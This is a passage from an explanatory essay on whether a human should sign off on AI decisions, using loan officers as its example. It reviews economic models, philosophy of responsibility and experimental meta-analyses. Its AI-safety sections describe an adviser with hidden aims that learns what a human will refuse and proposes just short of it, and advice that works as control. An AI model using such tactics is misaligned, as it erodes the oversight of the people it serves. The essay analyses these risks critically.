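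If β is 1, the two conditions are identical, so an officer who likes the lender's best option as much as her own works equally hard whoever decides. In this model, then, authority makes her read more only because reading helps her get the option she prefers.

To see the size of these effects, suppose that b = B = 1, g(e) = e²/2, α = 0.8 and β = 0.5.

| AI's chance of finding the best option | Officer's effort if she decides | Officer's effort if the AI decides | Lender's payoff if she decides | Lender's payoff if the AI decides |
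|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.725 | 0.692 |
| 60% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.740 | 0.728 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.845 | 0.908 |

The officer should decide if the AI finds the best option less than two-thirds of the time, and the AI should decide above that rate. (The working paper concludes that the AI should always decide with this effort cost, but it reaches that conclusion by mistakenly inverting the ratio of the two effort levels.) The lender would do better with no AI at all until the AI succeeds 75% of the time, because below that rate the lender loses more from the officer's reduced effort than it gains from the AI.

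Athey and colleagues give general conditions for these reversals. If E is at least α, the AI should always decide, because even an officer who knew everything would deliver only αB. The lender always prefers a better AI if the officer's aims are far enough from its own, or if her effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality. Otherwise the lender may prefer a less reliable AI than it could have. When the officer decides, the lender may even gain from an "antagonistic" AI, whose suggestions she dislikes so much that she works harder to avoid needing them. Athey and colleagues give no example of an organisation that has done this on purpose, and their model is theoretical, with no data on whether people really ease off.

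The case for giving the officer the decision depends on her sometimes succeeding where the AI fails. Suppose her reading could only reveal what the AI had already found. If the AI decides, she has no reason to read, and the lender loses nothing. If she decides, she still has some reason to read, because learning gets her b instead of βb. But each time she succeeds, she replaces the lender's best option with her own, so the effort that authority encourages leaves the lender worse off.

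So the result doesn't hold when the information is redundant. But it does cast doubt on whether a lender can establish that information is equal before choosing an arrangement. An officer with the file on her desk has equal information only once she has read it, and the arrangement affects whether she does. If an audit finds that officers add nothing to a model that already decides, that may be an effect of taking the decision away from them.

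Who has the right to decide also affects what information people share. A lender can give the model its officer's notes only if she hands them over. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whom the manager can overrule gains from helping her become informed only if β exceeds his own chance of being informed. If he expects to know the answer himself and likes her choices much less than his own, he does better if she stays uninformed. A subordinate with the right to decide always gains from a better-informed manager, because he can use her knowledge when his own search fails and ignore it otherwise.

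### When checking isn't worth the effort

An officer may share the lender's aims and still prefer not to work. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, modelled a person who receives an AI's answer together with the AI's chance of being right. She can accept the answer or solve the case herself, which costs effort. She earns a reward if the final answer is right and pays a penalty if it is wrong. She accepts the AI's answer whenever

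AI's chance of being right ≥ her own chance of being right − cost of effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a loan officer gains 3 from a right decision, loses 1 from a wrong one, and loses 0.4 in effort if she works through a file herself instead of accepting a model's answer. She will then do the work only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 0.4/(3 + 1), or 10 percentage points. If she would be right 90% of the time and the model 82%, she accepts the model's answer, because that leaves her with 2.28 on average, compared with 2.20 if she does the work. The lender then gets, on average, 8 more wrong decisions per 100 files than if she had worked through them herself.

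Holstein and colleagues stress that this over-reliance arises "even under perfect information". They mean that the officer knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are, not that both have the same evidence about the case. The result still holds when they do have the same evidence, but its implications depend on skill. If the officer and the model read the same file equally well, she saves effort by accepting the model's recommendation without reading the file, and the lender loses nothing. If she reads it better, the lender loses what her skill could have added, and the loss is hidden because she signed the decision.

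The gap narrows when she has more at stake. With a reward of 30 and a penalty of 10, the last term falls to 0.01 and she does the work. This gives some support to the view that holding officers accountable for their decisions changes those decisions, although in the model she only has to feel the consequences, whether or not she has signed anything.

To correct this, Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for cases she solves correctly on her own. It removes the distortion exactly when it equals the cost of effort divided by her chance of being right, about 0.44 in this example. They tested this on 180 people who classified 30 distorted images with advice from an AI that had the same images, so neither side had private evidence. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the case themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 pence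 if they had solved the case themselves and the AI's confidence was low. The maximum pay was £1.80 in every group.

The targeted bonus reduced over-reliance and improved the final answers. The flat bonus led some participants to pursue the extra pay in ways that made their answers less accurate. Holstein and colleagues had picked the images so that people outperformed the AI on a third of them, so extra effort could improve the answers more than a lender could count on. The targeted bonus also requires an AI whose confidence is low when it is likely to be wrong.

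### Approving a proposal and delegating the decision

An officer who can sign or refuse has a veto, and economists disagree about whether a principal should keep a veto or let a better-informed agent decide alone. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that the principal typically does worse by keeping the veto, unless the two parties' interests conflict severely. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, modelled a veto that leads the agent to drop poor proposals he would otherwise carry out, and found that the principal does better with the veto at any feasible level of conflict if such proposals are common enough.

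The benefit Marino describes does not show up as overrides, because the bad proposals are never made. It also depends on the proposer anticipating refusal. A scoring model that computes the same score whether or not an officer will read it would not give the officer this benefit, though its developers might provide it if they knew that officers would reject the model's worst output.

*Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) traced much of the disagreement to what happens after a refusal. Suppose a model proposes loan sizes between 0 and 1, and the best size for the lender is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Only the model has the facts that determine the best size, and its proposals are 0.2 too high, perhaps because its vendor earns more from larger loans. If the model decides alone, every loan is 0.2 too large, and the average squared error is 0.04.

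The lender could forbid loans above 0.8. The model would then choose its preferred size when that is 0.8 or less, and 0.8 otherwise, which reduces the average squared error to about 0.029. Mylovanov shows that a veto can achieve the same result without a list of permitted sizes, if a refused proposal is replaced by a standard loan of 0.8. The officer approves any proposal up to 0.8, because the standard loan would be at least as far from the right size. She refuses anything larger, so the model gains nothing by proposing it.

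If the agent's bias always runs in the same direction, a veto with a well-chosen default can reproduce any outcome that the principal could get by restricting the agent's choices in advance. In Mylovanov's restatement of Dessein's result, full delegation is better than a veto whenever the bias is no more than a third of the distance from the default to the top of the range. In lending, a refusal normally means no loan, so the default is 0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is then a third, and by that rule a model whose proposals are 0.2 too high should decide alone. With a default of 0.8, the limit falls to about 0.07, and the same model should face a veto.

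These comparisons assume that the model has facts the officer lacks, but in Mylovanov's example its proposal reveals them. The officer knows the model's bias, so when it proposes a loan of 0.5, she can work out that the right size is 0.3. She then has the same information as the model, but she approves 0.5 because refusing would produce a loan of 0.8 and she can't change the amount to 0.3. If she could, she would do so every time, and the model would no longer have a reason to make proposals that revealed the facts. Mylovanov finds that efficient outcomes in this setting require the principal to give up almost all power to revise proposals.

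That reason for restricting her authority disappears if she had the facts from the beginning. She could simply choose 0.3, and the lender would get the right loan without her consulting the model. An officer who starts with the same information as the model but has different aims needs the power to amend loans. If she can sign them but not amend them, she may end up approving loans that she knows are too large.

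### Who controls the menu

The same weakness can arise when the officer and the model agree about every fact. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies a proposer who needs another party's approval to change the status quo. Suppose the status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1 and the other party's ideal is 0.3. Anything up to 0.6 is at least as close to her ideal as 0 is, so a proposer who knows her ideal offers only 0.6. She accepts and is exactly as well off as under the status quo, because her veto protects her from a loss but the proposer takes all the gain.

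The outcome changes if the proposer doesn't know what she wants, because he may then offer a menu to reduce the risk of a refusal. Kartik and colleagues show that when her ideal is more likely to be near 0 than near 1, his best menu contains everything from 0 to 1. She then picks her first choice, 0.3. They also find that when he offers a range of options with his own ideal at the top, the range is narrower if she is more likely to share his aims.

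The party with the veto gets this power from private information about her preferences, so she loses it if the other side knows them too. A system trained on thousands of an officer's past approvals might predict quite well what she will sign. This would harm her only if the system or its vendor were also pursuing an aim of its own, which the models assume.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gives some reason to think that commercial AI systems have built-in aims. He argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even while managers keep formal sign-off. He tested GPT, Claude and two versions of Llama on 20 business decisions with two options each. One version of Llama had been through alignment training, in which a vendor adjusts a model towards chosen values such as safety and honesty, and the other had not. The trained version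 was much less able to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to, and the commercial models were at least as rigid as the trained Llama. Training also changed whose interests came first when models ranked a firm's stakeholders.

An organisation can rewrite its prompts but can't undo that training on a vendor's model, so the vendor has narrowed the options before any officer sees them. Park's experiments measured only what the systems recommend, with no human deciders, so they don't show that managers follow the recommendations. Some of the rigidity is desirable. Park points out that the constraints that keep a model from recommending something dangerous also reduce its range of legitimate recommendations.

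A loan officer can have the same information about an applicant as the model and still not know about a smaller loan that the model left off its list of options. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the decision. The bargaining model suggests adding the power to propose an alternative, because an officer who can only refuse a proposal of 0.6 will never get 0.3.

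### Discretion that keeps people honest

A veto can also draw out information that nobody would otherwise volunteer. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (Hu and Lei, 2022) considers an adviser who always prefers an aggressive policy to a mild one, and either to no change. The two policies are equally likely to be the suitable one, and only the adviser knows which is. For the policymaker, a suitable policy is worth 1, an unsuitable one is worth −3, and no change is worth 0. Without the adviser's knowledge, either policy is worth −1 to her on average, so she would make no change.

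She can do better by promising to approve every mild proposal and half of the aggressive ones, chosen at random. The adviser gets 1 from proposing the mild policy and, on average, half of 2 from proposing the aggressive one, so he gains nothing by lying. If he tells the truth, she earns 3/4 on average. The scheme requires her to refuse half of the aggressive proposals even though she knows they are all good, and an officer free to use her judgement would approve them. With equal information she would not need the scheme, because she could pick the suitable policy every time and earn 1.

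The loan applicant also has private information, which the officer and the model may both lack. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, studies how good an outcome a decision-maker can guarantee herself when people may respond to her rules in the least helpful way. The decision-maker publishes a rule that decides a share of cases, and she keeps discretion over the rest. Iakovlev interprets the rule as an automated system and the discretion as human judgement. Applicants always want the most generous decision, and their statements are free to make and impossible to verify.

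A lender that automates every decision can guarantee itself no more than it would get by ignoring applicants' statements. Because the lender is bound by its rule, the rule will act on those statements even when they have nothing to do with applicants' prospects. Leaving every case to officers' discretion gives the lender no better guarantee, because applicants can make empty statements that the officers then rightly disregard.

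Mixing the two can change this. Suppose that applicants describe their prospects as strong or weak. A rule decides a random half of the cases, giving a full loan to those who say "strong" and nothing to those who say "weak". An officer who draws the correct inference from each statement decides the other half. Applicants will use both statements only if both lead to the same expected loan, so the officer must give nothing to those who say "strong" and a full loan to those who say "weak". She will do this only if she is certain that the applicants who say "weak" are the strong ones. In the resulting equilibrium, all applicants say the opposite of the truth, and the officer learns each applicant's true prospects.

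The rule gets its half of the cases wrong in this example, so the example shows how the mixture makes people reveal information but isn't a sensible way to lend. Iakovlev's optimal scheme jointly sets the rule and the share of cases that humans decide. Under his assumptions, it asks applicants a single yes-or-no question and leaves few cases to humans. A lender that wants a guarantee therefore does better by leaving a few cases to humans than by automating every decision.

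The guarantee has a large gap because it excludes outcomes in which every applicant sends the same message, such as when they all claim to be strong. Iakovlev acknowledges that no scheme of this kind can prevent these outcomes. The argument also applies only to what people say about themselves, and much of a credit file consists of payments that the lender can check.

Within those limits, the result holds even when the officer and the model have the same information, because the applicant knows more than either. But the result depends on discretion, which an AI could also have. An AI that interpreted each statement afresh, without being bound by a published rule, would discipline applicants in the same way. An officer who signs whatever the rule produces would have no such effect, because applicants would face the same rule without her signature.

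## Arguments about responsibility, authority and influence

The right to decide can change what an officer reads and what an adviser proposes, and the decisions may then change too. Philosophers, lawyers and AI safety researchers have asked what difference would remain if the decisions stayed the same. A lender might have two branches that receive identical applications. In the signing branch, an officer reads every file and signs every letter, while in the automatic branch the model sends the letters itself. Over a year the two branches send exactly the same letters, as we would expect from the equivalence result for ideal, equally informed reasoners. Anyone who still prefers the signing branch needs a reason other than who got a loan.

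### Someone to answer for a refusal

Perhaps somebody ought to be responsible for each decision. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines make it hard to say who. People traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does. If the machine learns, neither can predict its behaviour, so Matthias concluded that neither can be held responsible for it. In his view, society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* points out that this argument assumes the machine itself cannot be responsible.

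In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem to war. He imagines an AI-directed aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers. The system has full knowledge of the situation and makes no targeting error, so better information would not have prevented the attack. Sparrow considers the programmers, the officer who ordered the mission and the machine itself, and finds that none can justly be held responsible. He concludes that using such weapons is unethical, because respect for an enemy requires that someone can answer for killing him. He also argues that the dead soldiers' relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why the soldiers were killed.

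A signature seems to close this gap, because the officer in the signing branch sees each decision before it takes effect and doesn't have to predict what the model will do. Sparrow accepts that human approval of every use of lethal force would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. He expects armies to abandon it, because the reasons for building autonomous weapons are also reasons not to make them wait for approval, and a faster pace of battle may make the operator "positively disadvantageous". But that prediction doesn't make approval less valuable while it lasts.

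A more direct objection is that a lender can arrange for someone to be responsible without having a person sign each letter. Champagne and Tonkens (2013) agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but they think a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous system does, which they call a "blank check". The lender's chief executive could accept responsibility in this way for all the letters the automatic branch sends.

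The applicant would then know whom to hold responsible, but the relatives in Sparrow's argument also wanted reasons. An officer who has read the file can explain a refusal from her own understanding of it. The executive would have to look up the file after a complaint, and the reasons he found might justify the refusal but wouldn't have led to it. For loans, this is a fairly small advantage of having the officer sign.

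*The Decision No One Authored* (Walton, 2026) reports two kinds of doubt about whether a responsibility gap exists. Tigard holds that the ways people hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cover new technology. Königs holds that nobody has properly specified when a gap would arise, and that its supposed harms are exaggerated. Lending supports these doubts. A scoring model with a fixed cut-off doesn't learn between one applicant and the next, and the lender can test it on last year's files before using it, so the model is predictable enough for the lender to be responsible for its decisions.

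### Blame without control

A signature may also assign responsibility to the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When the system fails, the operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation.

In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The operators shut off the emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water, and over a third of the core melted. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, although the automated system received that reading. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters where the accident began. Early newspaper reports mainly blamed human error.

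Thirty years later, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro. The autopilot could no longer function, and control passed to two fairly young pilots who had mostly flown aircraft in which the crew monitors more than it flies. The plane stalled, and all 228 people on board died. Airbus knew that the sensors on this model could ice up and was replacing them, but it hadn't yet replaced the ones on this aircraft. Elish found that American news reports focused on the pilots. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, and that wording hasn't changed for decades, though computers now do much of the flying.

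Neither accident closely matches the equal-information case. The operators at Three Mile Island knew less than the automated system, and the pilots had about four minutes to make sense of conflicting alarms. It seems much fairer to blame an officer who has the complete file and plenty of time to read it. But an officer may have only two minutes per file. And if the model has already drawn everything it can from the file, she would be blamed for losses that no reader could have foreseen.

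Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the mid-1980s, a software fault in a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. Patients' pain was the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong, and the press blamed the computer. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly in the immediate aftermath of highly publicised accidents, but the Therac-25 became news nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish studies public perception, mostly in the United States. A few famous accidents cannot show how often signers take blame they don't deserve, which only experiments can measure.

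If people can be blamed for things they didn't control, the name on a letter doesn't show who is responsible for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes separate responsibilities for those who make a prediction, recommend a decision, take it and carry it out. Whoever recommends a decision is responsible for the grounds of the recommendation, and whoever adopts it is responsible for using judgement instead of acting by reflex. If nobody used judgement, whoever is responsible for the recommendation is also responsible for the decision. An officer who signs a refusal by reflex may therefore be at fault for not reading, but the people behind the model are still responsible for the refusal, as they are when the refusal is automatic.

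### Whose judgement the letter expresses

An officer who does use judgement has a better claim to the decision, but philosophers disagree about what makes it hers. Ye (2026) argues in *When No One Owns the Judgment* that an academic peer reviewer may reasonably submit a criticism written by an AI if she has assessed it herself, agrees with it and can defend it. If she can't, nobody owns the judgement, even though she is formally responsible for it. In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML used hidden prompts to find reviewers who had broken a ban on using language models, but Ye points out that catching them this way gave little evidence of whether they could have defended their reviews. He suggests that institutions identify the judgements that somebody must be able to explain, endorse and correct.

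Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, separates three questions that people often group under "responsibility": who is to blame, who can justify the decision, and whose decision it was. He argues that the last depends on whose values the decision reflects. In his example, a recruiter called Susan uses a tool that ranks applicants, but she doesn't know how it weighs experience against education. If she follows the ranking, values she never endorsed have shaped the result, and the decision is less hers than if she had understood and endorsed them. Zeiser says this is true even if the tool's values happen to match hers and she might have chosen the same person unaided, because she needs actual insight into what the tool values.

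Zeiser discusses three remedies. The user could see and endorse the values built into the tool, adjust the tool to fit her own values, or use a tool that reports facts without recommending anything. The third remedy is limited, because designers make value judgements when they choose what to measure, which data to use and what counts as fair. For example, a default score still reflects somebody's view of what counts as default.

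It is less obvious why a lender or an applicant should care whether the decision is the officer's own. If each officer adjusted the model to her own values, two applicants with identical files could get different answers. The lender wants its letters to reflect its own policy. Zeiser leaves open which decisions need to be the decision-maker's own.

Walton's account, published as a preprint, suits organisations better. He describes a firm that buys a hiring system designed to predict "high performers". The recruiter can override it, but nobody at the firm has decided what a high performer is, or whether that is what the firm wants for this job. Nobody has therefore authored the hiring decisions, even though the recruiter controls them. A lender would be in the same position if it bought a credit score without asking whether the score measured what it wanted to know.

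Defenders of "meaningful human control", a standard that came out of the debate on autonomous weapons, could reply that they already condemn the hiring system. The version by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven requires that a system respond to the relevant moral reasons and that its behaviour trace back to a person who understands it. If "high performer" reflects a bad idea of merit, the hiring system fails the first requirement. Walton answers that a system can respond to the right reasons without anyone having exercised judgement. His example is software that ranks support tickets by how likely they are to escalate, using a definition that nobody disputes. Its operator never decides how good a prediction must be before she acts on it.

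Walton argues that authorship requires judgement in five tasks: setting the system's purpose, setting standards for its output, checking that output, accepting it, and settling the final form that someone stands behind. An organisation can settle the purpose and standards once, or adopt them from a profession, as a doctor does when she corrects and signs a clinical note that an AI has drafted. The other three tasks require fresh judgement on each output, so by this rule the letters from the automatic branch have no author, however carefully the lender set it up.

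Yet Walton also says that a human who set the ends and standards can be answerable even if she is not involved at the moment of action. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and whether the signature is necessary depends on which is right. For loans, the second, more lenient statement seems more plausible. A lender that has chosen the purpose, tested the model and decided how many letters to check has made every judgement except that each letter is right. The officer in the signing branch does make that judgement, but it never changes a letter.

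### Following advice and obeying

An officer who always agrees with the model may be taking its advice or obeying it. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz distinguished advice from authority in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Advice gives a person a reason to believe something, which she weighs along with everything else she knows. An authority's directive replaces her own weighing of at least some of those reasons. In Raz's example, two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who must decide based on the reasons that already apply to them. They then act on his decision without reopening the argument.

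Economists ask who holds real authority, but Raz asked when authority is legitimate. An authority passes his main test, the normal justification thesis, if a person would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons herself. It can pass without having more information than she does, as long as it uses the information better.

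Suppose the model is right about 90 files in 100 and the officer about 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree about 26 files, and the model is right about 18 of those. She gets 90 files right if she always follows the model, 80 if she always follows her own view, and 85 if she sides with the model in half of their disagreements. When both have the same file, their mistakes will probably overlap, and she is then even less likely to be right when she disagrees. So Raz's test favours the better judge, even if it is a machine, unless she can tell which of her disagreements are sound. If she and the model are equally good judges with the same aims, she gains only time and trouble saved by following it, which Raz also counted among the possible benefits of authority.

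A lender can tell its officers to follow a model's score, and they are then obeying the lender, even though the model itself has no authority because it doesn't intend anyone to obey it. Raz added in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) that authority is legitimate only on matters where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Under this limit, a matchmaker with an excellent record would have no legitimate authority over someone's choice of spouse. The limit gives the officer little protection, because she has no comparable interest in making up her own mind about a stranger's loan.

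The officer can always follow the model and still exercise judgement. She has to judge whether it is reliable, and she can look for clear mistakes without redoing its work. Raz illustrated this with a long sum. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong, even if the error is tiny, whereas a total that is out by several thousand may look normal. Similarly, the officer might notice that someone has typed an extra zero in an income. If 3 of the model's 10 mistakes are of this kind, she can get 93 files right by correcting those and following the model on the rest.

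Neither kind of judgement requires a person to sign each letter. The lender can decide once whether the model is reliable, and a supervisor with a veto can catch an extra zero before the letters go out.

### What the applicant is owed

The applicant may feel he has a right to have a person decide his case, regardless of who is responsible or who reasons best. The law professor Aziz Huq examined that claim, mainly for decisions by the state, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considered four possible grounds for the right: the overall accuracy of decisions, the affected person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for decisions to be reasoned and individual, and harm to others. He found that none of them justifies a general right to a human decision, and proposed a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

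Most of these grounds look even weaker when the two branches are compared. If the letters are the same, the signing branch is no more accurate. The chance for applicants to participate could be a reason to prefer it, but once an applicant talks to the officer, the officer and the model no longer have the same information. The officer can give reasons for a refusal, but an applicant in the automatic branch can learn which changes to the file would have produced an offer, and might find that more useful.

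The argument that people should be treated as individuals is harder to dismiss. According to Zeiser, the philosopher Binns argues that only human judgement can respect the particulars of a case. An officer who reads the file herself might notice that the model's categories don't fit an applicant. But she would then send a different letter, and the two branches would no longer have the same outcomes.

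In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher thinks the legitimacy of public decisions depends partly on people being able to take part in them and understand them. He worried that "algocracy", his word for government by algorithm, would prevent both if the systems were opaque. Equal information doesn't remove this worry, because an officer can know every entry in a file without knowing how the model weighs them. Danaher considered resisting such systems and adapting to them, and he doubted that either would fully work.

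Even if the officer understood the model perfectly, the applicant wouldn't understand it any better. Ji (2026) similarly complains in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the professional who uses the system and neglects whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and reshape it. A right of appeal would help the applicant more than the officer's signature does.

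Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Karen Levy and Daniel Susser, in *Strange Loops* (2019), asked whether it matters that a person appears to be making a decision, regardless of whether one is. In lending, a person may or may not appear to decide, and may or may not actually decide, which gives four possible combinations.

| | A person really decides | No person decides |
|---|---|---|
| A person seems to decide | The officer reads the file and signs the letter | The model sends a letter with the officer's printed signature |
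| The decision seems automatic | Staff behind the scenes make an "instant online decision" | The website says that a model decides, and it does |

One argument is that a mismatch between the apparent and actual decision-maker makes it harder for individuals to decide how to deal with automated systems and for the public to govern them. An applicant who thinks an officer has weighed his file may not bother to appeal, or may appeal to her sympathy when he should be checking the data. Voters who think officers still decide are less likely to ask for rules about models. These harms can occur even if the officer would have written the same letter. But labelling the decision as the model's would prevent them, so the argument is a reason to avoid false signatures, but doesn't show that lenders need an officer to decide.

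In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) gave the misleading use of "human in the loop" that name, after "greenwashing". They suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions, and suspecting humanwashing if none is evident. This test would rightly flag the printed signature. It would also flag the conscientious officer in the signing branch because, like the override rate, it does not distinguish agreement from inattention.

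### Advice that is always followed

AI safety researchers have worried less about single decisions than about how much power a very capable adviser might gain. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012) that the field was neglecting a safer kind of system, which he called tool AI. A tool works out which action looks best and shows the result to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. Google Maps, for example, suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user.

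One objection is that advice amounts to control if people always follow it. If a loan officer would approve anything the model recommended, the lender could remove her without changing any decision. An officer who approved every recommendation this year but would have refused an absurd one does limit the model's control. However, an adviser with its own aims could get around that limit by learning what she refuses and recommending something just short of it, as the proposer does in models of veto bargaining.

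A human who has the same information as an AI adviser has some protection against being misled, because advisers often mislead people by choosing what to tell them. This protection weakens as AI systems become more capable, since the human may have every fact about a case and still be unable to follow the AI's reasoning.

Ji describes a form of influence that equal information does little to prevent. He borrows the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between opting for a future, confronting it as one's own choice, and drifting into it through inertia or circumstance. An AI system that ranks careers can leave someone with plenty of options and the feeling of having chosen, although the ranking has already determined which futures look realistic. He gives the example of a student who picks computer science because AI seems to have made the degree valuable, while AI is also changing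 the entry-level jobs it leads to. Complete information about the student wouldn't help much, because neither the student nor the system can know in advance what living that life will be like.

Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), compared tools with oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out a command and wait for the next; and sovereigns, which pursue broad aims on their own. He concluded that oracles, genies and sovereigns differ less in what they could ultimately bring about than in how people could control them. For example, an oracle's owner could ask it how to build a sovereign. An approval step is therefore one safety measure among several, and its value depends on how well the person can judge what she is approving.

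The writer Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), doubted that people would keep the approval step. He expected agents to win commercially because they act without waiting for a person. He also expected them to become more capable, because a system learns better when it can choose which data to gather and what to try next. The second argument has little bearing on a fixed scoring model, but the first applies directly. A lender that makes an offer within a second will take customers from one whose officer needs until the next day to sign. Sparrow's prediction about armies relies on the same competitive pressure.

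Competition removes only the steps that customers, auditors and regulators don't insist on, though, and banks still have a person sign off on their accounting for loan losses. A law requiring a human signature from every lender would also remove the commercial advantage of skipping it. Such a law wouldn't bind lenders abroad, and foreign competitors matter most in the case of weapons.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes making the system itself safer instead of relying on a person at the end of the process. Its "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions, state how uncertain it was, and have no goals of its own to pursue in the world. If it worked, officers would no longer have to worry about an adviser with hidden aims, which requiring an officer's signature does little to guard against. But a company could still generate its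 letters directly from the system's answers. The paper also suggests using Scientist AI as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the risk of harm is too high. No person would authorise each block, so a system without agency would be making decisions autonomously.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. Economies and states serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and that need shrinks each time AI takes over one of these roles. This could happen even if no individual decision got worse. Officers in the signing branch could halt a policy they found outrageous by refusing to work, because no letters would go out without them. The automatic branch would keep sending letters even if its supervisors, who have only a veto,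 stayed at home.

The officers would have little leverage if the lender could switch to the automatic branch overnight, which is easy when the model already produces the same letters. They would have more leverage if the law required their signatures, or if many lenders had to switch at once. They would also need to recognise a policy worth refusing, and officers who have agreed with the model on every letter for a year have had no practice at refusing.

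## Experiments on accuracy: human with AI against AI alone

The comparison assumed that the signing branch and the automatic branch sent the same letters. A real officer would change some of them, and experiments can show whether her changes help. The most useful design has three arms: people judge a set of cases unaided, an AI judges the same cases alone, and people judge them after seeing the AI's recommendation. The difference in accuracy between the second arm (autonomous AI) and the third (advisory AI) measures the effect of the human's authorisation.

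Many experiments do not measure how accurate the AI is alone. They can show that advice makes a person more accurate, but this is much easier than showing that the person with advice is more accurate than the AI. A person with poor judgment who copies a good model on half of her cases improves a lot and still does worse than the model.

### The average over many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled experiments that tested humans alone, AI alone, and humans with AI. They found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified. These reported 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, and 370 effects. To compare results across different tasks, they expressed each effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium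 one.

People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% CI −0.39 to −0.07). The results behind that average were sharply divided.

| Experiments | Person with AI, against the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| The person alone beats the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The AI alone beats the person alone | −0.54 |
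| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Producing open-ended content | +0.19 (could be chance) |

Deciding on a loan means choosing among fixed options, and a good scoring model usually beats an officer's unaided judgement, so lending falls in the two rows where a human with AI does worst.

Adding a human helped in one task and hurt in another, though the same researchers ran both with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People classifying photographs of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than an AI overall are also better at telling when to trust it. A simpler possibility is that people stick to their own view about equally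 often however good the AI is, which reduces accuracy much more when the AI is the better judge. That can't fully explain the bird result, because choosing at random between an 81% judge and a 73% judge can't produce 90% accuracy. The participants must have sided with the AI mostly when it was right.

An earlier study, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), criticised previous work on AI explanations for using tasks in which the AI was far more accurate than people, so they could do no better than copy it. It tested 1,626 users on three tasks and found that, in every condition, people working with the AI were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Explaining the AI's reasons did not significantly improve accuracy over showing only its confidence.

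The meta-analysis has an important limit for the loan officer's case. Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features that might account for the variation, including explanations, confidence scores and the type of participant, but not whether the person had information that the AI lacked. The −0.23 therefore combines both kinds of experiment. The baseline is also demanding because it uses whichever of the human or the AI did better in each experiment, while an organisation has to choose between them before it knows the results. In small samples, some of them did better by chance.

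Most of the systems in that analysis were not generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* and found nearly the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Results were better when the human and the AI handled different parts of a task, although this finding comes from an exploratory comparison between studies that differ in many other ways.

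The 2026 paper, still a preprint, used AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract data, and its authors checked only 30 papers at each stage. Extraction errors could change the figures slightly, but they are less likely to explain why the combination did worse than the better of the human and the AI alone in two separate literatures, one of them gathered by hand.

### When both sides have the same evidence

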